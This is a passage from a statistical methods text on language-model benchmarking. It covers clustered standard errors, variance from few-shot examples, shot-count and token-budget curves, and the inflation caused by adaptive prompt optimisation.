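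### Passages, translations and templates

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM puts the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H and 1.88 times on MGSM. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question.

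Templates can produce even stronger clustering. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on recommending maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the 95% interval for a model scoring 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5 points. The benchmark could not distinguish three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

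For each design effect, the last column of the table gives the coverage that the unadjusted sup-t interval for the winner would have in the running example.

| Benchmark | What related items share | Design effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | A passage, with about 3 questions | 1.2 | 96% |
| Running example | A cluster of 10 | 1.9 | 88% |
| MGSM | A question, in 10 languages | 3.5 | 72% |
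| DROP | A passage, with about 16 questions | 9.3 | 48% |
| DiagnosticIQ | A rule, with about 45 questions | 40 | 24% |

Many benchmarks have no obvious passages or templates. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for clusters in the text of the items. They converted each item into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 benchmarks and subsets scored above 0.6, including GSM8K (0.71), GPQA (0.65) and HumanEval (0.64). These scores are weaker evidence of dependence than they appear, because the statistic compares the items with points scattered uniformly through the space, and almost any collection of real text would look clustered by comparison. Similar text also doesn't prove that a model's errors are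 correlated, and only correlated errors affect the standard error.

Safety tests are especially prone to this problem because their writers often produce many variants of one attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that clustering makes an unsafe model more likely to produce no harmful answers in a test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts. With 520 independent prompts, it would produce no harmful answers in 0.5% of tests. If the prompts form 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, this rises to 2.6% under a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate. Kaur recommends this kind of model over putting the effective number of prompts into the binomial formula, which here would mean using 520/1.9, or 274 prompts, and would give 6.4%.

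### Repeated attempts at the same item

Repeated attempts at the same item also form a cluster. If success rates are evenly spread, as in Miller's example, the correlation between two attempts at an item is V_between/(V_between + V_within), which is one third. Suppose someone runs a 30-question mathematics contest 64 times and treats the results as 1,920 independent items. They will compute a standard error of 1.1 points, but the design effect is 1 + 63/3 = 22, so the true standard error is 5.4 points.

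Measured correlations are often of this size or larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which makes the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. When language models grade the same answer ten times, the grades are even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten grades on the VerifyBench dataset were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

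Repeated attempts at the same item are not independent, so analysts should average the attempts at each item and compute the standard error from those averages. They must also state whether a rate refers to prompts or to responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw out a harmful response. Users receive single responses, but the share of responses that are harmful can't be estimated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

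Scores from too few attempts can also be unreliable, because run-to-run noise can be large on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on the contests AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40). A standard deviation of 15 points is hard to believe, because if a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Either the 15 points are the distance between extreme runs, or something in each run pushed many answers the same way.

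Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least ten runs. Averaging fewer can leave visible noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on one contest under three seeds, even though each score was already an average over eight attempts per question.

Picking the best setting can inflate the score even when each setting is averaged over ten runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and recommend comparing models at each model's best temperature. With ten runs of 30 questions and Miller's V_within of 1/6, the run-to-run noise in each average is 2.4 points. If all eleven temperatures were equally good, the best average would be roughly 3.7 points too high. This applies even to a claim about those 30 questions alone, since each temperature has its own random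 runs.

### One set of worked examples for every item

A developer who tests "five shots" usually draws five worked examples and puts them in front of every item. Examples that happen to be unhelpful lower the score on all the items together, so the whole benchmark is a single cluster.

Let σ_E be the standard deviation of the population score from one draw of examples to another. The variance of the observed score, as an estimate of what five shots achieve on average, is

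σ_E² + σ²/n.

Adding items reduces only the second term. If σ_E is 2 points, the standard error in the running example is 2.9 points with 500 items, 2.1 with 5,000 and 2.0 with 50,000.

Whether the interval should include this variance depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy those exact five examples can treat them as part of the prompt, and the earlier intervals hold. A claim that five shots are better than none has to allow for other examples the developer might have drawn. σ_E cannot be estimated from a table of scores with only one draw of examples per shot count.

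Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, studied how the choice and order of examples affect accuracy. For eight models and eight datasets, they drew five sets of 20 examples, put each set in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy as they added the examples one at a time. On average, most of the gain came from the first eight examples. Within individual orders, however, accuracy did not level off and was still fluctuating at 20 examples. Depending on the example chosen, a single example could make a model much more or much less accurate than no examples. All eight models are old and have at most 13 billion parameters, so current models may be less sensitive to the examples used. A developer can check this by comparing accuracy across a few random draws.

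With d draws of examples, each run on all n items, the variance becomes approximately

σ_E²/d + σ_I²/n + σ_EI²/(dn),

where σ_I² is the variance between items and σ_EI² covers everything specific to one item under one draw. Two-way resampling estimates the total. It picks d draws and n items at random, with replacement, and averages the scores in the resulting table. The spread of these averages over thousands of repetitions is the standard error. For a sweep, every setting uses the same resampled items, and each repetition also yields a largest t-statistic from which to find the critical value.

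With five draws, resampling captures only about four fifths of the first term. If the draws were the main source of error, the multiplier would need to be 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. Resampling also counts the third term up to three times, which offsets some of the shortfall. An alternative that takes less computation is to draw new examples for every item. The variation from the choice of examples then averages out across items, and the ordinary formula applies to the average over draws, but the developer no longer has a single prompt to deploy.

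### Standard errors computed by cluster

When the clusters are known, the developer doesn't need to estimate r. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of [sum of (score − mean) within the cluster]²).

If the items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations from the mean add up, and the square of their sum is large. If the items are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

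When items are clustered, the sup-t calculation uses each prompt's clustered standard error, and the simulation draws one random multiplier per cluster instead of one per item. The multiplier applies to every row in the cluster and every column of the table, which preserves the correlations between related items and between prompts. In the running example, this widens the interval from ±5.4 to ±7.5 points. Resampling whole clusters also accounts for these correlations, and Chandrahas's software library includes a function for it. If questions share a passage and each has several attempts, clustering by passage accounts for both sources of correlation.

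Clusters affect comparisons between prompts differently. A difficult passage can lower the scores of both prompts, and the loss cancels fully in the difference only if it is the same for both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro into 14 subjects and looked at the differences between neighbouring models in the top ten. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but with 859 questions per subject that gives a design effect of 1.88. Two pairs had design effects of 31.5 and 6.7 because one model's advantage was concentrated in a few subjects. A prompt could likewise help in some subjects and not in others. The inflation of the winner's score also depends on how clustered the differences between prompts are. In the running example, it rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points if they are as clustered as the scores, and stays at 1.7 if they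 aren't clustered.

Correlation within a subject isn't always a reason to cluster by subject. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled. If the claim is about new questions in the same 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed and their differences add no uncertainty. Clustering by subject is right for a claim about subjects outside the benchmark.

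Mixed-effects models can also handle clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats a score as the sum of a language model's average, a random effect for the cluster, a random effect for the question, and noise. A prompt's average can replace the language model's average to compare prompts. The method agrees with Miller's if the correlation is the same in every cluster, so a disagreement suggests that the correlation varies. The fitted variances also show how much of the variation comes from clusters and how much from single questions.

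Such a model is easy to specify wrongly. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, Mandujano Reyes first included an effect for the subject but none for the question. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, and adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30. In another test on simulated data, the software estimated both random variances as zero, which hid the clustering completely. Even the full model assumes that a subject raises or lowers all models equally, so it would not capture the concentrated advantages in *Resolution Diagnostics*. That requires an extra effect for each combination of subject and model, or of subject and prompt.

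### Items in time order

Some items, such as forecasting questions written each day about the same events, have no clear clusters but are related to their neighbours. The Newey–West method from econometrics calculates standard errors for this kind of data by adding products of residuals from nearby dates to the variance, with less weight on dates further apart.

Li and Liao proved that sup-t bands for a series regression remain valid with standard errors of this type. Li, Liao and Gao (2020) implemented the method as a Stata command in *Uniform nonparametric inference for time series using Stata*. The command fits the curve, estimates the joint variance of the weights with a chosen number of time lags, and simulates normal vectors with that variance to find the critical value. In their example with 215 observations, allowing for five lags reduced the largest t-statistic from 11.2 to 9.8.

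Li and Liao's result doesn't extend Kang's guarantee to dependent data, because they take the number of series terms as given. Their critical value covers all points on one fitted curve, not a search over several fits as Kang's does. A prompt sweep is more like comparing many forecasting models by their average losses over the same period, a use that Li and Liao mention but don't develop. For a fixed list of 20 prompts, a developer could estimate the joint variance of the 20 scores with the Newey–West method and simulate from it as before.

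A Newey–West standard error is appropriate only if the order of the items is meaningful. Most benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order, and shuffling the file would change the standard error without changing any of the answers.

### Few clusters, or unknown ones

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from the econometricians Cameron and Miller that about 50 clusters are needed, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. The running example has 50 clusters, but MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are too few.

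Bowyer and colleagues showed that ordinary intervals fail on small benchmarks even when items are independent, and that clustered intervals also fall short there. The clustering in their simulations was severe, with a within-cluster correlation above one third in most cases. They favour a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. If the clusters are of equal size, a simpler option is to treat the cluster averages as the data and use a t distribution. With 14 clusters and a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts, the multiplier is about 3.7 instead of 3.02.

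Data from only one cluster can't show how much clusters differ. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested several models on AIME contests from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between years, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 contests. A sweep on the 2025 contest alone may find the best prompt for that contest, but it can't produce a valid interval for AIME questions in general, however many times the developer runs it.

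If nobody recorded which items are related, the best evidence is usually the source document or template each item was made from, or the original item it paraphrases. Without such records, Llewellyn and colleagues infer the clusters from the meaning of the text and treat the number of clusters as unknown. On four sets of attack prompts and two small models, they found that the usual count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method predicted results on held-out prompts better than statistical models without clusters.

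Their intervals are for a different quantity, however, because the method gives every cluster equal weight. They also include uncertainty about success rates in the benchmark's clusters but not about clusters it lacks. On one set of attacks, the ordinary 95% interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, while theirs was 24% to 28%, even though they counted fewer independent prompts. A developer who wants the population score can still use the inferred clusters to compute clustered standard errors.

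A developer can also calculate how much clustering would undermine a conclusion. Suppose the best of 20 prompts scores 74% on 500 items, and the developer wants to claim a population score above 65%. If the items are independent, the one-sided multiplier of 2.36 puts the lower bound 4.6 points below the score. The margin is 9 points, so the claim holds up to a design effect of (9/4.6)², or about 3.8. It would hold with clustering like MGSM's, but not with clustering like DROP's.

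## Shot counts and token budgets whose effect is not smooth

Unlike prompts, shot counts and token budgets have a natural order, so a developer can fit a curve of score against either one. Let x be the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the logarithm of the token budget, and let g0(x) be the population score at that x. A curve with K terms, fitted to the scores at several values of x, estimates g0. K and the shot count are easy to confuse because both are whole numbers that a developer might search over. Kang's guarantee is for a search over K, such as trying a cubic term in the curve, which doesn't change the target g0(x). Going from 8 worked examples to 16 changes x and therefore the target.

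A fitted curve can reduce the number of model runs needed, and it gives estimates for untested shot counts. Both advantages depend on the true curve being smooth.

### What smoothness buys

If the curve has s well-behaved derivatives and the spline's order is high enough, the largest approximation error of a K-term spline shrinks at least as fast as 1/K^s as K grows. Doubling K halves this bound when s = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when s = 2.

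A developer who knows s can work out how many terms are enough, because K has to grow faster than n^(1/(2s + 1)). That is n^(1/5) for the curve with two derivatives described earlier (s = 2) and n^(1/3) for a curve with one (s = 1). The largest K in Kang's simulations grew like n^(1/3), which is fast enough for two derivatives but not quite for one.

If the effect has a jump, no rate of increase in K is fast enough, because a continuous curve must miss by at least half the jump on one side or the other, whatever K is. Extra terms narrow the stretch where the fit is poor, but the largest error stays the same size. This violates one of Kang's technical conditions, which requires the largest approximation error over the whole range to shrink to zero, even for an interval at a single x.

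Suppose a model's population score is 70% with up to 256 worked examples and 64% with more. A smooth curve passes through about 67% at the drop, so it is 3 points too low at 256 examples. Suppose also that the curve's estimate at 256 examples has the same standard error as an ordinary 70% score, and that the developer uses the multiplier of 2.65 from the prompt sweep.

| Items | Interval | Coverage at 256 examples |
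|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±5.4 points | 88% |
| 1,000 | ±3.8 points | 72% |
| 2,000 | ±2.7 points | 39% |
| 5,000 | ±1.7 points | 2% |

More data makes the interval worse because it narrows around 67%. Searching over K doesn't help if every candidate is a continuous curve that approximates the drop poorly. The developer is also likely to want an interval for the last shot count before the drop, where the approximation error is largest, because that shot count is the best one if the score rises with the number of examples until the drop.

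### Shot curves that fall

Several studies have found that scores can fall as the number of examples grows. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models with up to 1,024 examples. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer altered arithmetic rules, such as a plus sign that means multiplication, from examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) compared few examples with many on reasoning tasks.

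The last column of the table gives the approximate number of test items at which each fall would exceed 1.96 standard errors if the errors at the two shot counts were independent. Testing both shot counts on the same items usually lowers this number.

| Model and task | Source | Scores | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | Ou and colleagues | 76% with 256 examples, 73% with 512 | 1,600 |
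| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH500 | Honda and colleagues | 86.3% with 8, 82.3% with 400 | 630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI | Ou and colleagues | 76.8% with 512, 66.7% with 1,024 | 150 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, altered arithmetic | O'Brien and colleagues | 8.0% with 64, 1.8% with 512 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MathQA | Ou and colleagues | 48.3% with 256, 23.2% with 512 | 25 |
| openPangu 1B, ARC-Easy | Ou and colleagues | 67.9% with 8, 18.2% with 128 | under 10 |

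The fall on OpenBookQA may be noise. Ou and colleagues give neither the number of test questions nor a standard error. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 325 questions would be enough to rule out noise from the questions, but the choice of examples also adds noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across draws of examples, the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The fall on MATH500 is also weak evidence, because the test had only 100 questions. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a 4-point fall would be about 1.7 standard errors.

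The falls on MathQA and ARC-Easy are far too large to be noise on a test of any reasonable size, and the altered-arithmetic result comes from 2,025 problems. Scores can also rise sharply. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 512, the Qwen model that lost 25 points on MathQA gained 31 on SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems.

Smooth curves can go down, so a real fall in the score doesn't prove that the curve is rough. Kang's theory doesn't require the score to keep rising. On MathQA, a steady loss of a tenth of a point per example would produce the same two scores as a sudden collapse at example 300. To tell a steady decline from a sudden drop, a developer has to run shot counts in between. If there is a single sudden drop, halving the range of shot counts eight times narrows it down to two neighbouring counts.

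### Where a cliff could come from

Answer format is one possible cause of a cliff. Automatic scorers usually give no credit for an answer they can't read, so the score is the share of readable answers multiplied by the accuracy among them. If 86.3% of readable answers are right and 5% of answers become unreadable, the score falls to 82.0% with no loss of mathematical ability. Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did worse on academic tests and made more format errors with many examples than with few. They attribute the decline partly to those errors and suggest that the long input may distract the model from the required format.

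Some of the scores in *AdapShot* look like format failures too. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test, usually with four options, so 18.2% is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.3% with no examples on QNLI, which has two possible answers. In the altered-arithmetic test, the smallest Qwen model gave unreadable answers 61.5% of the time with no examples and 20.1% with 32. A developer who records format errors separately can check whether they caused a drop in score, and if they did, a more forgiving scorer might remove the drop.

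Context limits are another possible cause. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, Llama3 8B improved from 18.4% with no examples to 32.7% with 64, then dropped sharply after 128. Its context window held at most 256 examples. The scores were averages over five test sets of 405 problems, and at the shot counts reported they varied between sets by only 1 to 2 points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain a sharp drop. However, the score with 64 examples had a standard deviation of 14.3 points across four wordings of the instruction, so the size and position of the drop may depend on the prompt.

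*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) overgeneralizes in concluding that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many. GPT-5's score on the altered arithmetic rose from 73.7% with 8 examples to 83.8% with 64 and 87.7% with 512.

### One order of examples or the average over many

The curve of score against shot count can be rough or smooth, depending on the claim. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *From Few to Many* that a few influential examples produced much of the benefit of a long prompt. On a shape-recognition task, Gemini 1.5 Pro did at least as well with roughly the 10 best examples as with the 30 worst.

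Suppose one example in a pool of 150 raises the score by 10 points and the others have no effect. A developer who adds the examples in a fixed order sees the score jump by 10 points on reaching that example. If the order is random, the chance that it is among the first x examples is x/150. The score averaged over all orders therefore rises in a straight line, by 1/15 of a point per example, even though each order has a 10-point jump.

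This may be why Schoch and Ji found that accuracy within individual orders was still fluctuating at 20 examples. The rough curve is the relevant one for a developer who will deploy one fixed list of examples, while a general claim about 64-shot prompting requires the smooth average, which takes several draws of examples to estimate. Wan and colleagues drew their trend lines with a local smoothing method, which would blur any jump. The line for one of their tasks rises, levels off and then declines, but a smoothed line cannot show whether the decline was sudden.

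### Token budgets

Curves for token budgets can look much smoother, partly because of how researchers score them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On right-or-wrong tasks, a run counted as solved from its first correct submission onwards. As tokens increase, each run's score can therefore jump from zero to one but never drop back, so the average across runs can never fall.

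That shape comes from the scoring rule. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The effect was strongest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who receives the last answer could therefore get worse results with a larger budget.

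The gains from larger token budgets varied widely. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

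The FrontierMath curves are too noisy to show whether the population curve is smooth. They come from 12 tasks with five runs each, so every solved run raises the curve by 1.7 points. If all five runs solve a task at about the same cost, the curve climbs 8.3 points almost at once. The standard error from having only 12 tasks could be as large as 14 points.

Noise also affects where a curve seems to level off. McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as still rising at the cap if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is at least 1 point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points for that doubling. A single run solved in the second half of the budget is enough to meet this threshold on FrontierMath, and two runs out of 500 are enough on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues present the threshold as a descriptive convention, and it can't support stronger conclusions.

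With this scoring rule, though, a developer doesn't need smoothness at all. A run with a cap of 10 million tokens also shows whether the model would have succeeded with 3 million, provided that the model doesn't behave differently when it has a lower cap. The population curve is then the cumulative distribution of the number of tokens needed for success, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for it. With n independent tasks, each run once, the whole population curve lies within

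√(log(2/0.05)/(2n))

of the observed curve with at least 95% probability. That is 6.1 points for 500 tasks, 13.6 for 100 and 39 for 12. The band holds at every budget up to the cap at once, so the developer can choose a budget after looking at the curve, and it holds whatever the curve's shape. Beyond the cap it gives no upper limit.

### One average for each shot count

Shot counts don't have this property, because a run with 512 examples doesn't show what would have happened with 256. But a developer can run every count of interest and average the scores at each one separately. Suppose the eleven counts are 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. The eleven averages are then a series regression with K = 11, in which each term equals 1 at one shot count and 0 at the others. This regression can match any pattern at those counts, so it has no approximation error. The intervals are the same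 as for a list of eleven prompts, and they remain valid even if the score changes abruptly between 256 and 512.

Fitting a curve to the scores adds little precision if all the counts use the same items. If the errors at different counts have a correlation of 0.8, even averaging the scores from all eleven counts would reduce the standard error only from 2.05 to 1.85 points, and that average would be right only if the curve were flat. A fitted curve can therefore make the intervals at most about 10% narrower.

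Fitting a curve is more useful when model runs are expensive. A developer could split the 500 items among the eleven counts, which takes 500 runs instead of 5,500. With about 45 items per count, each count's average has a standard error of 6.8 points. Fitting a curve with K = 3 lowers the typical standard error to about 3.5 points, but the intervals are valid only if three terms can approximate the true curve closely.

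Smoothness also matters when predicting scores at shot counts that nobody ran. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% on QNLI with 256 examples and 76.8% with 512. A straight line through those scores, with the shot count on a log scale, predicts 75.6% for 1,024 examples, but the actual score was 66.7%.

Unlike shot counts and token budgets, prompts have no natural scale along which to fit a curve. A developer could try to create one by measuring how similar the prompts are, but similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores, as swapping "excludes" for "lacks" showed.

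### Why the data can't show how smooth the curve is

A developer who believes the score changes smoothly can state that belief as an explicit limit. Suppose the score changes by at most 5 points per doubling of the shot count, and by at most 2.5 points over half a doubling on a log scale. On that scale, 362 shots is halfway between 256 and 512, so the score at 362 is within 2.5 points of the score at either end. Apart from noise, the average of the two measured scores is therefore within 2.5 points of the score at 362, and adding 2.5 points to each end of the average's confidence interval preserves its coverage. But the limit is an assumption, and on MathQA the score changed by 25 points between 256 and 512 shots.

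It is generally impossible to estimate the limit from the data and use a narrow interval whenever the curve turns out to be smooth, though that would be better. Suppose a developer runs 500 items once each, with token budgets spread evenly over a log scale, and scores only the final answer. The true score is 70% at every budget. If the developer knew that the score was the same at every budget, averaging all 500 results would give an interval of ±4.0 points.

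A second curve matches the first except for a dip to 55.5%, which covers 2% of the range around the budget of interest. Only about ten runs fall in the dip, and their average has a standard error of 14.5 points, which is also the depth of the dip. An interval that is valid for both curves must contain 55.5% in at least 95% of datasets from the second curve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma limits how well any test can distinguish the two curves from such similar data, so the interval must also contain 55.5% in at least 74% of datasets from the flat curve. It must contain 70% in at least 95% of those same datasets, so in at least 69% of them it contains both values and is at least 14.5 points long. Someone who knew the curve was flat could use an interval 8 points long.

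Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that if a confidence interval must be valid for a whole class of curves, its average length for a smooth curve can't be much shorter than the length needed for the rough curves in the class.

Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence Bands in Density Estimation*, avoided the problem by excluding the curves that cause it. They kept only curves whose roughness at fine scales also appears at coarser scales, where the data can measure it. The excluded curves are rare in a mathematical sense, but a score that is steady except for one narrow dip is the kind of curve that causes the problem. Kang adds that their method still needs undersmoothing, so a researcher may have to search again for a large enough K.

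### What other methods add

Chen, Christensen and Kankanala (2021), in *Adaptive Estimation and Uniform Confidence Bands for Nonparametric Structural Functions and Elasticities*, give a procedure that chooses K from the data and widens the band to allow for the remaining bias, so nobody has to decide how many extra terms to add. In large samples, the band is narrower than one based on undersmoothing. For a smooth shot curve with many measured counts, this would improve on Kang's method. But the guarantee again covers only a restricted class of curves, which must have a minimum degree of smoothness, so it doesn't cover a curve with a jump.

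Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping*, study kernel regression, which averages nearby observations. The bandwidth, or width of the neighbourhood, plays the same role as K: a narrow one gives less bias and more noise. Their critical value depends only on the weighting scheme and the ratio of the largest bandwidth tried to the smallest, so a researcher can look it up in a table. It is between 2.2 and 2.8 in typical applications. For plain averages with constant noise, the correlation between the estimates at two bandwidths is the square root of the ratio of the narrower bandwidth to the wider. A search over bandwidths of one to five times the smallest then needs a critical value of about 2.7.

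This adjustment corrects for the search but not for the bias, which the researcher still has to address. In the example with a drop from 70% to 64%, a neighbourhood centred on the drop takes half its observations from each side and averages 67%, which gives the same error as the smooth curve. A neighbourhood entirely on one side has no such error, so a local average is safe away from the drop if the bandwidth is small enough.

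Kang also mentions bias correction, which estimates the main part of the approximation error and subtracts it. Cattaneo, Farrell and Feng derived formulas for doing this in some types of series regression. These corrections rely on the curve's derivatives, which don't exist at a jump.

Outside knowledge can help locate a jump that the data can't reveal. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, for example, the software replaced earlier parts of a run with a summary once the running context passed 130,000 tokens. A developer who suspects a jump at a known threshold can add a term to the regression that equals 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The other terms then only have to fit the remaining variation, which may well be smooth. The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores, and the extra term doesn't account for jumps anywhere else.

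## Searches that write new prompts in response to scores

The sup-t interval for a sweep requires a list of prompts that the developer wrote before seeing any scores. Automatic prompt optimisers don't work from such a list. Zhang and colleagues describe several. OPRO has a language model propose new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. EvoPrompt combines a language model with evolutionary search, in which the better prompts become the parents of the next generation. MIPRO searches over instructions and worked examples together. People do the same thing by hand when they look at the results, rewrite the prompt and try again.

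Kang's theorem doesn't cover searches that write new prompts in response to scores, because it requires a candidate set that doesn't depend on the data. Economists can easily avoid this problem because their number of terms is a whole number that can't exceed some maximum. They can compute the critical value for every number up to that maximum, and the list will contain any set chosen using the data.

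The same solution works for prompts if the optimiser only picks from a fixed library. With a library of 18 prompts, an interval that allows for all 18 is valid however the search chose among them. But most optimisers write new text, so no list contains everything they might try.

### How luck builds up over rounds

Suppose an optimiser writes ten variants of a prompt, scores them on the usual 500 items, keeps the best, and writes ten variants of that one. After five rounds it has scored 50 new prompts, and the developer reports the best score from the last round. Suppose also that every prompt has a population score of 70%, so no edit makes a real difference.

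A variant of a lucky prompt keeps most of its luck, because it gets most of the same items right. If the correlation between the errors of a variant and its parent is 0.8, a variant starts with 80% of its parent's error on average. The rest of its error is new and has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 2.05 = 1.23 points. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so each round turns an average error of e into

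0.8e + 1.54 × 1.23 = 0.8e + 1.9.

The winner's average inflation starts at zero and rises to 1.9 points after one round, 3.4 after two, 4.6 after three, 5.6 after four and 6.4 after five. Fifty prompts written in advance would give an inflation of only 2.1 points with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, and 4.6 points even with independent errors.

The final error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which determines the coverage of each interval.

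| Interval for the final prompt | Multiplier | Points either side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 4.0 | 4% |
| Bonferroni, 50 prompts run | 3.29 | 6.7 | 61% |
| Bonferroni, 100,000 possible prompts | 5.03 | 10.3 | over 99% |

For 50 prompts written in advance, the second interval would have at least 95% coverage. That guarantee fails here because the calculation treats the 50 prompts as fixed. With a different set of 500 items, another prompt would probably have won the first round, and the optimiser would then have written 40 different prompts. The smaller sup-t multiplier computed from the 50 columns of scores has the same fault.

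### Counting the prompts that could have been written

Any of the ten prompts in the first round could have won, and each would have led to a different ten in the second round. The second round therefore had 100 possible prompts, the third had 1,000 and the fifth had 100,000. The last row of the table applies the Bonferroni correction to all 100,000.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the general rule behind this count in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the interval for each possible result of a search fails with probability at most β, the interval for the result the search returns fails with probability at most β times the number of possible results. This is because the returned result's interval can fail only if at least one of the possible results' intervals fails.

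The correction is usually too large because many of the possible prompts are near duplicates. If every pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.8, a multiplier of about 3.7 would be enough, and the interval would extend 7.6 points on either side. But a developer can't estimate correlations for prompts that nobody wrote.

The number of possible final prompts depends on how much information from the scores the optimiser uses. In the example, it uses only which of ten prompts scored highest. OPRO also uses the scores themselves. A score on 500 right-or-wrong items can take 501 values, so ten scores have 501¹⁰ possible combinations. Over the four rounds that influence a later one, this allows about 10¹⁰⁹ final prompts.

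The normal approximation is unreliable that far from the centre, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval for any scores between 0 and 1. With N possible prompts and n items, a 95% interval extends

√(log(2N/0.05)/(2n))

to either side of the score. The table gives the result for 500 items.

| What the search learns | Possible final prompts | Points either side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50 prompts written in advance) | 50 | 8.7 |
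| Pass or fail for up to 50 prompts, stopping at the first pass | 50 | 8.7 |
| Pass or fail for 50 prompts, with at most two passes | 1,276 | 10.4 |
| Which of ten prompts won, over five rounds | 100,000 | 12.3 |
| Pass or fail for 50 prompts, with no limit on passes | about 10¹⁵ | 19.6 |
| All ten scores in each of five rounds | about 10¹⁰⁹ | 50 |

If a developer sees only whether each prompt passes or fails, and stops at the first pass, the search widens the confidence interval no more than a fixed list of prompts would. Every earlier result must have been a fail, so the developer could have written down in advance which prompt would follow one fail, two fails and so on. If the developer sees full scores instead, the interval becomes useless.

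The count is valid only if, before the search starts, the developer limits both the number of rounds and the number of different results the optimiser can receive in each. The same results must always lead to the same next prompts. An optimiser that samples its suggestions at random meets this condition if the developer fixes the random seed beforehand. The items may influence the prompts only through these results. Nobody needs to know the rule for writing the next prompt, so the count also works when the optimiser is a person who sees only the permitted results.

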